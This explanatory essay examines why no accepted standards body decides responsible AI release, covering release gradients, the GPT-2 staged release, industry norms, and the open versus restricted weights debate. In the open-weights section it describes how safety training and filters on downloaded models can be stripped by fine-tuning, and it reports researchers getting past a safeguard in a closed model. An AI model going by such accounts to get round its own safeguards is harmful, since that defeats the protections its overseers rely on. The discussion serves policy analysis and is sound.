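# Why no standards body decides the responsible release of AI systems

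## What releasing an AI system means and what a standards body would do

Releasing an AI system means making all or part of it available to people outside the organisation that built it. A company can let the public type questions into a chatbot, sell programmers a connection to the model behind it, or publish the model for anyone to copy. These choices differ in how much outsiders can learn and do, and in how much control the developer keeps afterwards. A system that helps a programmer find a flaw in software can also help an attacker find it, so developers, researchers and governments have argued since at least 2019 over which systems should be released, to whom and in what form. Many technologies have a recognised body that writes the rules for such decisions, but AI release has none that all the parties accept.

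### What a developer can release

An AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. An interface gives people much less access. They send the model input and get output back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

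An AI system includes more than its model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts into three overlapping groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query or adapt them. The second is whatever helps outsiders analyse risk: the training data, the results of the developer's own evaluations, and documentation of how the data was put together and who worked on it. The third is whatever helps them rebuild the model, such as the training code, the configuration settings and a technical paper on the training process. Developers hold back training data partly because it may raise questions of privacy, consent or intellectual property, and training code because it may help a competitor or someone with bad intentions. The overlap is awkward because the same data set can help a researcher look for bias and a rival copy the model. Calling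 a system "open" or "closed" therefore tells readers little unless they know which parts are meant.

### Six levels of access

From the systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman drew up a scale of six levels.

Only the developer, and sometimes only a single team within it, can use or inspect a fully closed system. The developer may still announce the system, as DeepMind did with its language model Gopher, but the public then sees only the outputs the developer picks.

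In a gradual or staged release, the developer gives access in steps and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners did research. The method works only if nobody gets access to a later stage early. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

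With hosted access, the developer runs the model and gives people a simple way to use it. Solaiman's example is Midjourney's image generator, which people reach through a website or a bot on the chat service Discord. Users can do little more than enter a request and look at the result. Cloud-based access goes through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in this way. Researchers can do substantial work through an API. For example, a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI let them work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The developer can still log what users do, limit how much they do and cut them off.

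The developer loses that control once people can download the system, as they could with Meta's language model OPT-175B. People usually call this level "open weights". The developer cannot see what happens to a copy, and anyone who has one can remove the safety filters. The main limit is hardware, since an ordinary computer is unlikely to be able to run a very large model. In a fully open release, the developer also publishes all the remaining parts, including the training data. EleutherAI did this with GPT-J, which it published along with a data set called the Pile.

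A developer can also gate access, or choose who gets it. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model. It is unreliable for a downloadable model because researchers share the files with each other, though Solaiman thinks it still creates a barrier.

The scale is slightly inconsistent, because staged release is a timetable while the other five levels are states a system can be in. Solaiman classes GPT-2 as "staged", for example, though it has long been available for download. The scale still reflects a real trade-off. A more open system is easier for outsiders to audit and study, but its misuse is harder to contain, while a more closed one leaves more power with a few wealthy companies. Some releases also cannot be reversed, because a developer cannot recall weights that strangers have already copied. A public demonstration can be withdrawn, as Meta did within three days with Galactica, another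 of its language models, after people pointed out that it could produce disinformation.

The scale lacks a rule for choosing a level, and Solaiman did not claim to have one. She noted that even the length of a staged release had no standard.

Release does not include a developer's internal use of a model, such as using it to help train the next one, so a rule that covered only release would not restrict that use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, urged Congress on 30 November 2026 to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train the next ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

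### What was missing in 2023

Solaiman wrote that there was "no standards body or default convener" for discussions of safe release. A convener is a body that the parties to a dispute agree to let bring them together to settle it. A default convener would be the one everybody turns to without first arguing about whom to ask.

Some organizations were already discussing how to release AI systems responsibly. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group with members from industry and civil society, had worked on norms for publishing research, and Stanford University had called for community norms on releasing models. Efforts like these "made space for discussion", in her words, but they lacked the authority to settle the question.

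So each developer decided for itself. One argument for this is that the people who built a system probably understand it best. Solaiman objected that understanding a system is different from knowing what it will do to the world, which takes a mix of expertise that one organisation rarely has. She also doubted that in-house review could be independent, and pointed to conflicts of interest at Google that could keep internal critics from publishing their findings. Her own employer, Hugging Face, funded the paper and also had an interest in the question, since it runs a platform where developers share models for download. That is a reason to read her weighing of openness with some care, but it hardly affects the observation that no standards body existed.

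Solaiman's claim holds for release, although standards organisations were already working on other aspects of AI. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, lists a 2022 standard that defines AI terms and a 2023 standard that gives general guidance on managing AI risk. Neither standard covers whether a developer should publish the weights of a particular model.

### Standards, norms, laws and company policies

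The word "standard" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, which Roberts and Ziosi take from the standards organisations themselves, a standard is a document of rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, reached by consensus among the members of a recognised body and approved by that body. Bodies that write such documents by a fixed consensus procedure are called formal standards organisations, and the three main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In the wide sense, which some scholars prefer, a standard is any rule from a body of experts that people follow in practice, including the rules of a business consortium. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "has standards" comes from switching between these senses. The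 narrow sense is more useful here because the question is who has the standing to decide.

A norm is looser. It is a habit that people in a field expect of each other. Model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails, are an example. Solaiman found that many companies published some documentation of this kind although nobody enforced it. A company policy may be long and exact, but the company that writes it can also rewrite it. The safety frameworks in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards are company policies.

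A law binds the parties whether or not they agree with it, but it need not contain a standard. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The developers still write the frameworks themselves. An order to a single company, unlike a law, can affect a release without giving other developers a rule to follow. The US Commerce Department issued such an order in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

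A legislature can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it in a law. The European Union's AI Act does something close to this. A company that follows the standards of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to comply with the Act.

### Five jobs

A body that decided what counts as responsible release would have five jobs: bring the parties together, agree with them on what is at stake, agree on a test, write the rule by a procedure they accept, and make sure the rule is followed. Solaiman did not set the jobs out this way, but her account of what responsible release would need contains most of the material for them.

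Bringing the parties together is hard because some of them are not currently represented anywhere. Large developers are mostly in Western countries, but their systems are used worldwide. Solaiman wanted a new third-party body to convene the discussion, and she saw that developers would need some incentive to keep participating. A company that already makes its own release decisions gives up some control when it agrees to share them.

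Members of a standards body would have to agree on which harms count, which is partly a question of values. Researchers found that the safety filter on Stable Diffusion blocked mainly sexual images and let violence and gore through. Whoever designed it had judged sexual images worse to generate than violent ones, and a different culture might well have judged the opposite. The larger disagreement is over closed models. People who most fear misuse will tend to see them as the cautious choice, while people who most fear that a handful of companies will control the technology will see them as the danger.

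A test would turn the agreement into a measurable threshold that a model either meets or misses. Solaiman wrote that in 2023 there was no clear standard for when a system is safe enough for broad public release. Some effects may not appear until after deployment, when they are hard to trace to a particular system. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

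The procedure for writing a rule matters even when the rule is good, because those who lose by it also have to accept it. When Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November 2026 that included mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could absorb the costs and small ones could not (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Whether or not Sacks is right about these proposals, any rule that the largest developers draft will face the same charge. The usual answer is a consensus procedure that includes other parties, which takes time.

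The last job is enforcement, which depends on the earlier ones because, as Solaiman pointed out, nobody can enforce responsible release without first defining it. Enforcement also depends on the form of release. A developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to break the rule. With open weights, a licence may forbid harmful uses, but the owner has to find the violation and pay to pursue it, and cannot monitor what people do with their copies. A rule for open weights would therefore have to take effect before release, which makes the test much more important.

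One organisation doesn't have to do all of this. Somebody might convene the discussion, a technical body might then write a test, and a government might enforce it. The sections below cover the jobs roughly in this order, followed by the institutions that governments and companies have proposed.

### No body, or too many

"AI release has no standards body" can mean either that no such body exists or that several exist and none is recognized by everyone. In the first case somebody has to found one, but in the second, founding one may just add another that not everyone recognizes.

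Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, describe a situation like the second case across AI standards in general. The Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading developers), the engineering consortium MLCommons and government AI safety institutes all publish guidance, benchmarks or technical reports that often function as formal standards do. Interviewees said this overlap was one reason few companies had adopted the formal standards. The overlap also allows forum shopping, in which a company or state chooses the body most likely to give the answer it wants.

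The list grew in November 2026. On 10 November, Australia's government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for companies with the most advanced models and propose a regulator to enforce them, but there was no draft law yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On 18 November, an expert panel advised California's governor that the state should set its own safety standards. Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call" that commits them to common technical standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

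On 4 December 2026, the second kind of absence applied to AI safety standards in general. Several bodies wrote or planned standards and some governments tested models, but no single body had the recognition of all the leading developers and governments. The first kind applied to the release decision, since no body had the accepted task of saying whether a given model was ready. The developer decided unless a government stepped in. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

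## Early attempts to bring the field together, 2019 to 2023

People in the field began trying to agree on how to release AI systems in 2019, when OpenAI held back most of GPT-2. Over the next five years, a company, a non-profit group, a university and three competing developers each tried to start a common discussion. All found people willing to talk, but none asked a developer to give up the final decision on release.

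### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model writes by predicting the next word, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained why the company was withholding the full version of GPT-2. People might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but not the training data, the training code or the full model's weights. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It expected that some researchers could rebuild the model, but aimed to limit their number at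 first and give everyone else time to discuss what such systems would do.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to speak of a "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. The four versions had 124 million parameters (February), 355 million (May), 774 million (August) and 1.5 billion (November). In May the company also listed the factors it had considered, including how easily each size produced coherent text and how soon others might publish something similar. It set no threshold for any of them, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said in advance what would end a stage.

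Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public got them. Irene Solaiman, who was then at OpenAI and later wrote the 2023 paper on release, led the company's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The report summarised the contract that OpenAI offered its partners. A partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, so the binding rules in the GPT-2 case applied mostly to the outside researchers.

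Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, which used the most readable samples from each version, readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real New York Times articles. Because picking the best samples can overstate a model's ability, they ran a second study with 300 stories from each version and no human selection. The largest version did only slightly better than the 774-million one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 355-million version did significantly worse than both. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

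The second study mattered for the last release because holding back the largest version would protect people very little if the version already public was nearly as convincing. But the larger increase in credibility had come with that public version, which OpenAI had released before these results appeared in October.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism had more worrying results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of political writing (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and generated about 50 texts with each model. The texts mostly matched the ideology of their sources and used similar vocabulary. The researchers then tested Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, on a small sample, and it missed most of the texts from the fine-tuned models. But it almost never flagged human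 writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged texts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

The University of Oregon was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could detect the output of fine-tuned versions of the model. In August OpenAI had said that its partners' research would factor into later release decisions. When OpenAI published the full model in November, Solaiman and colleagues reported no results from either university. OpenAI relied partly on its own monitoring. It had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no sign that they were building anything. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

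Other developers had released larger language models before OpenAI reached the last stage of its release, so that stage was more useful as a demonstration than as a safeguard. OpenAI said it had finished the stages anyway to give the community a test case of the whole process.

The objections began in February. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation that the company wanted hype. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have done so, and agreed that the question needed people from several fields. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that the field cannot progress unless researchers consider misuse. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right,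 but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

EFF's objection seems the most important for anyone convening a discussion. Only OpenAI had the full model in February, so the people it was inviting to debate the danger could not check how serious it was. The partners later supplied some evidence, but OpenAI had chosen them.

Some researchers built their own copies of GPT-2 without waiting for the debate. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had little warning of this work, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had got. They asked AI organisations to set up ways of telling each other about such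 efforts. They also concluded from their contract negotiations that no single way of sharing models could be standardised, though they published a template for others to adapt.

### Publication norms at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI was better placed than OpenAI to bring the field together, since its members came from both industry and civil society. Its first event on responsible release was a dinner it held with OpenAI in early March 2019, where guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group was given a hypothetical breakthrough, such as software that finds security flaws automatically, and had to decide whether to publish it.

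*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports a survey of 20 AI researchers taken after a dinner. Some thought openness was the best norm in almost all cases, others thought a review before publication might be useful, and the rest preferred sharing within trusted groups. Although they disagreed about which norm was best, they agreed that if the field was going to restrict openness, it should standardise the norms rather than leave each organisation to design its own. The sample was small, and the paper calls it unscientific.

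The guests also thought a review could only delay a result, since another organisation may publish something similar within months or a few years. The delay is useful only if somebody builds defences during it. Computer security already uses delay in this way. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it a fixed period to fix it. AI often has no equivalent of the maker, because no single company can, for example, stop people from believing fake videos.

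Two years of meetings led to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations. It says individual researchers should disclose more in their papers, including the computing power they used and the consequences they foresee, and make it normal to discuss those consequences. Research managers should review likely harms earlier in a project and commend staff who point them out. Conferences and journals should consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that look risky.

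Conferences had some power over researchers, who want their papers accepted. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had required authors to add a statement of broader impact. But a developer can skip peer review and announce a model on its own website, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that some AI research bypasses review and that the field had no consensus, since some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern. Of the six tasks it left for later, creating advisory bodies and developing common protocols for releasing products would have come closest to a standards body.

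### A review board for research access

By 2022 the developers' approaches to release differed more than before. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, a project led by Hugging Face, favoured broadly open release. OpenAI gave the public access through an API, and Microsoft gave API access to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that developers should not each set release policies alone. They warned that one developer could harm everybody by releasing something dangerous, and that developers who did not share their experience would each have to rediscover the same problems. They proposed a review board for foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many different tasks.

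A developer would first announce which models were available for study and what research it most wanted. A researcher would then write a two- or three-page proposal explaining the question, the access needed (an API might be enough, or the work might require the weights) and the plan for managing ethical and security risks. Researchers who had sent the same proposal to another developer would disclose this so that the reviewers could coordinate.

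The board's chairs would pass the proposal to at least three members, including the developer, who would judge its scientific merit, importance and ethics plan. These reviewers could question the researcher, who might accept less access or revise the proposal. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it. The developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board, but others would be able to see that it had done so. If it approved the proposal, it would give the researcher what they needed.

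Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of such decisions, much as courts build up case law. This was a sensible answer to the problem the dinner guests had run into in 2019, because people who disagree about openness in general may still agree about whether one researcher should see one model for one purpose. Liang and colleagues wanted the board to include members from universities, companies and civil society, because the public would have no reason to trust a board that developers dominated, while a board without developers might get nothing done.

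The board would have dealt only with access for outside researchers. Liang and colleagues excluded product launches and trials with users, so a company could have offered a chatbot to millions of people without consulting the board. A company could also have kept a model away from the board by never inviting proposals, and the board would have had no power over developers beyond the ability to embarrass them.

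The proposal was a blog post, and Liang and colleagues wrote that the design needed more experimentation and discussion. If a board was operating by 2023, it had not become the convener Solaiman was looking for.

### Guidelines for deployment

On 2 June 2022, two weeks after Stanford's proposal, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint principles for releasing language models to users. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that developers publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and build the means to enforce them. Developers should also test their models, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about misuse, seek a wide range of views, and treat the workers who review model outputs decently.

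All three companies sold access to their models through APIs, and they drew the principles from that experience. OpenAI, which had opened its API in June 2020, learned from running it that people often misused it in ways other than those the company had feared most. But selling API access was a narrow basis for rules meant to apply to everyone. The companies hoped the principles would also be useful for open models, yet some of the enforcement tools they listed, such as limits on how much a customer can use the model and monitoring for unusual activity, work only if the developer runs the model.

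Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support, which OpenAI printed below the text. The three companies praised the effort but did not promise to follow the principles. None of the developers that favoured open release was among the listed supporters. There was also no arrangement for checking whether any company, including the three that wrote the principles, followed them. Percy Liang of the Stanford group also sent a statement, in which he welcomed the principles but added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result, a mild criticism of three companies writing the rules for everybody.

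The Partnership on AI tried to run a more legitimate process the following year. It worked with more than 40 institutions, and its working group included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, as well as from research and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Partnership then published *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a website where a developer describes its model and gets a list of recommended practices.

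The developer first chooses one of three capability levels for its model. "Specialized narrow purpose" models do one limited task, such as generating music. "Advanced narrow and general purpose" models include chatbots and programs that imitate voices. "Paradigm-shifting or frontier" models are well ahead of the current state of the art. If a model could fit two levels, the developer should pick the higher one. The developer then chooses a type of release: open access, restricted access through an API or a hosted service, closed development, or a research release meant to share knowledge rather than serve as a product. These four types are coarser than Solaiman's six levels of access, but the scheme also accounts for how capable the model is, which her scale left out.

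The Partnership on AI lists 22 possible guidelines, and more of them apply as a model becomes more capable and more widely available. All 22 apply to a frontier model with restricted access, including testing by outsiders before release, reporting of safety incidents, and a policy for when to withdraw a model. People disagreed most about publishing the weights of frontier models, and the Partnership provides no such list for developers that want to do this. It advises them to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, and says that open access may become viable later if adequate safeguards are demonstrated. It does not say who would judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

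The top level, called frontier, was also hard to define. It was for models significantly beyond those that already existed, and the Partnership gave GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, as an example of the middle level. The guidance included no measurement for separating the two levels, and each developer classified its own models. A cautious company and a bold one could therefore put similar models on different levels, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

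### Attendance without commitment

The Partnership on AI brought rivals together to discuss responsible release, but nobody got them to accept a body that would decide the matter. It probably helped that a company could join the working group without agreeing to anything, which kept the risk low. The Partnership stated that the guidance did not represent the views of contributors or their employers and was not meant to replace regulation.

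All of these efforts were voluntary, and none gave an outside body the power to decide whether a particular model should be released. In the GPT-2 case, the company that built the model made that decision itself. The Stanford board would have considered individual models, but only for particular researchers and only as an adviser. A developer that ignored the 2022 principles or the Partnership's guidance would have lost some goodwill at most, and might have gained customers by releasing sooner.

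One objection is that this standard is too strict, because habits can spread without anyone enforcing them, and there is some evidence that they did. Solaiman and colleagues listed several developers that acted cautiously in 2019. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington released Grover, which can both write and detect fake news, in stages and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face kept some of its internal models private. Salesforce published an analysis of social effects along with its model CTRL. Stanford's proposal drew on the GPT-2 report when it recommended releasing models in stages, and staged rollouts were the Partnership's main advice for frontier models in 2023. Documentation also spread. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2, and by 2023 Solaiman found that many companies were publishing similar documents.

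It is harder to say how much of this the convening caused. The list of cautious developers comes from OpenAI, which wanted its experiment to look like a success. OpenAI borrowed the model card from other researchers. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers also has a good commercial reason to keep the weights private, whether or not it worries about misuse. Developers that had no such business, or that believed in openness, mostly released theirs. Three years after GPT-2, Liang and colleagues still found policies ranging from open release to publishing only a paper.

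The practices spread, but they remained optional. A developer could release in stages and decide for itself how long each stage should last, or publish a model card and leave out whatever it liked. In 2019, Gokaslan and Cohen had read the same arguments as Leahy and published their copy anyway. By the end of 2023, these efforts had not given anyone the authority to rule that such a decision was wrong.

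## The dispute over open and restricted release

The researchers who copied GPT-2 disagreed about open release, and by 2026 large companies were publicly arguing over the same question for much more capable models. A standards body would face this disagreement too, because people who mainly fear misuse and people who mainly fear concentrated power want a release standard to prevent different harms.

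In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by dozens of companies including Nvidia and Meta, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days later. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put the two companies on the same side on 22 July, but OpenAI signed the letter within five days of that report.

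### The case for open weights

The signatories argue that a closed model is not safe merely because it is closed, since attackers can break into it and it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If an economy depends on a handful of such models, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, they argue, many teams can test a model, look for flaws and build safeguards, and defenders get tools comparable to those attackers use. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), likewise argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, TechCentral reported in July 2026.

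Open weights also allow research that an API does not. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that several kinds of research on safety and on how models work internally need the weights. Other researchers need a model without safety filters. One team used such a model to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Companies also regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Some questions, such as where a model's bias came from, also require the training data, which most developers of open models do not release.

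The dispute is also about power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do, and everyone who builds on it has to accept that decision. People who have the weights can change the model's behaviour to suit themselves. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, made the point angrily in November 2026. He accused Dario Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed, and compared him to Ottoman rulers who restricted printing to keep control of dogma. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* adds that historians question some accounts of those restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a calmer, libertarian case that the danger to worry about is a government that favours one kind of model over another, at a cost to innovation and liberty.

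Customers also care about cost. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build on models, but do little to reduce the power of the few firms that supply chips and computing capacity. Nvidia, one of those firms, signed the letter.

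### The case for restriction

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) granted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because those models might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

Supporters of restricted release argue that developers cannot rely on safeguards once a model's weights are public. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can get round that training, and in 2023 no method reliably prevented this. An attacker can also fine-tune the model to strengthen a dangerous ability or add a new one, so the model the developer tested before release may differ from the one the attacker uses. The developer also cannot undo the release. If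 it publishes a repaired version, careful users may switch, but a malicious user has good reason to keep the old one.

Safeguards on open models could still be removed in 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that researchers had found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, but requests to downloaded open models bypass that kind of screening.

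Amodei's July reply, published by Anthropic, is milder than LeCun's description of him suggests. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. He says tests should confirm or rule out this worry, and he wants them to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

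Axios noted that closed-model companies stand to gain when their open competitors face more scrutiny, and David Sacks has raised the charge of regulatory capture here as well. The charge is a fair reason for suspicion, but both sides have commercial interests, and those interests do not show who is right about the viruses.

The main disagreement is over whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories cite the history of open-source software, where many people can inspect and repair the code. Seger and colleagues think the comparison fails because flaws in a model take more time and money to study than flaws in ordinary code, often have no straightforward fix, and can't be reliably fixed for everyone who has built on the model. They seem right about flaws in models. Their objection is weaker against the signatories' other claim, that defenders can use open models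 to find flaws in ordinary software, because those flaws can still be repaired in the usual ways.

### Whether developers answer for misuse

People who agree that strangers will misuse a model may still disagree about whether the developer is to blame. Solaiman cited a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and reported that about half believed professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release. The survey's original figure was 59%.

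*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed active researchers in May and June 2022, defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the field's main professional association. It received 327 responses from that group, about 5% of those eligible. One question asked whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed or weakly agreed, including 74% of women and 53% of men. On average, respondents had guessed that 57% would agree, which was close to the actual result. Only 41% thought that governments should regulate NLP systems.

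The figure is at best a rough guide. Michael and colleagues admit that the statement was vague, since the answer depends on how easy the misuse is and how the developer releases the system. The statement also differs slightly from the question of whether a release is responsible, because someone could think a release unethical and still hold the criminal responsible for the crime. The sample overrepresented the United States, which accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of the association's members. Researchers in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Their underrepresentation seems more serious now than it did in 2022, because Chinese companies have become the leading publishers of open weights.

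A larger survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Almost a quarter of the answers mentioned misuse, overuse or something similar, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But people can worry about misuse without thinking that the developer should have prevented it.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the argument about misuse more precise by asking how much an open model adds to the harm people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. They call this addition the marginal risk. For example, if an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, and that information is also on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk.

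Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the misuse risk of open models has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then works out how much of this harm happens without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, she looks for evidence of what open models add. Finally, she asks how easily new defences could deal with the added harm, and states her assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

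Kapoor and colleagues worked through the example of automated searches for software flaws. In early 2024 attackers already had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program many unusual inputs until something breaks, and a free toolkit called Metasploit. Defenders could run the same tools first and repair what they found, and some companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model maliciously for this purpose. It was also unclear whether keeping a model closed would help much, because a request to find a bug can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. They judged the marginal risk of open models in this area to be low.

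Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, judging the marginal risk from open image models to be considerable. Photoshop and cruder AI tools had existed for years, and one automated service had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open models made it much easier for unskilled people to produce images of a particular person, and there were already real victims. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible.

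The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. In late September 2026 Anthropic challenged that kind of rating, arguing in a report that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*.

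Even if new evidence settled the dispute about what GLM-5.3 can do, it would not settle which baseline to compare the model with. Suppose attackers can find 20 serious flaws in a hospital's software with conventional tools, and 50 with the open models already in circulation. A developer wants to publish a new model that would raise the number to 55. One reviewer compares it with what attackers already have, counts five more flaws and approves. Another compares it with a world without open models, counts 35 more and objects.

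The reviewers agree on every number. The first can point out that refusing release would still leave attackers with 50 flaws, since nobody can recall the older models, and would deny honest users a better one. The second is blaming the new model for much harm that the older ones made possible. But she can reply that ten releases in a row might each add five flaws, and that the first reviewer would approve all ten. The first baseline seems more sensible for one developer deciding about one model, but whoever writes a standard has to consider the combined effect of all ten releases.

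A third baseline is the same model behind an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API's safeguards work. If attackers can easily get around them, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

Anthropic has itself argued from the first baseline. The US imposed export controls in June 2026 after Amazon researchers got round a safeguard in Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. According to TechCentral, Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same things. A defender of GLM-5.3 could make a similar argument if earlier open models can do what it does. The cases differ because Anthropic could repair or withdraw Fable 5, but Z.ai could not do this with copies of GLM-5.3.

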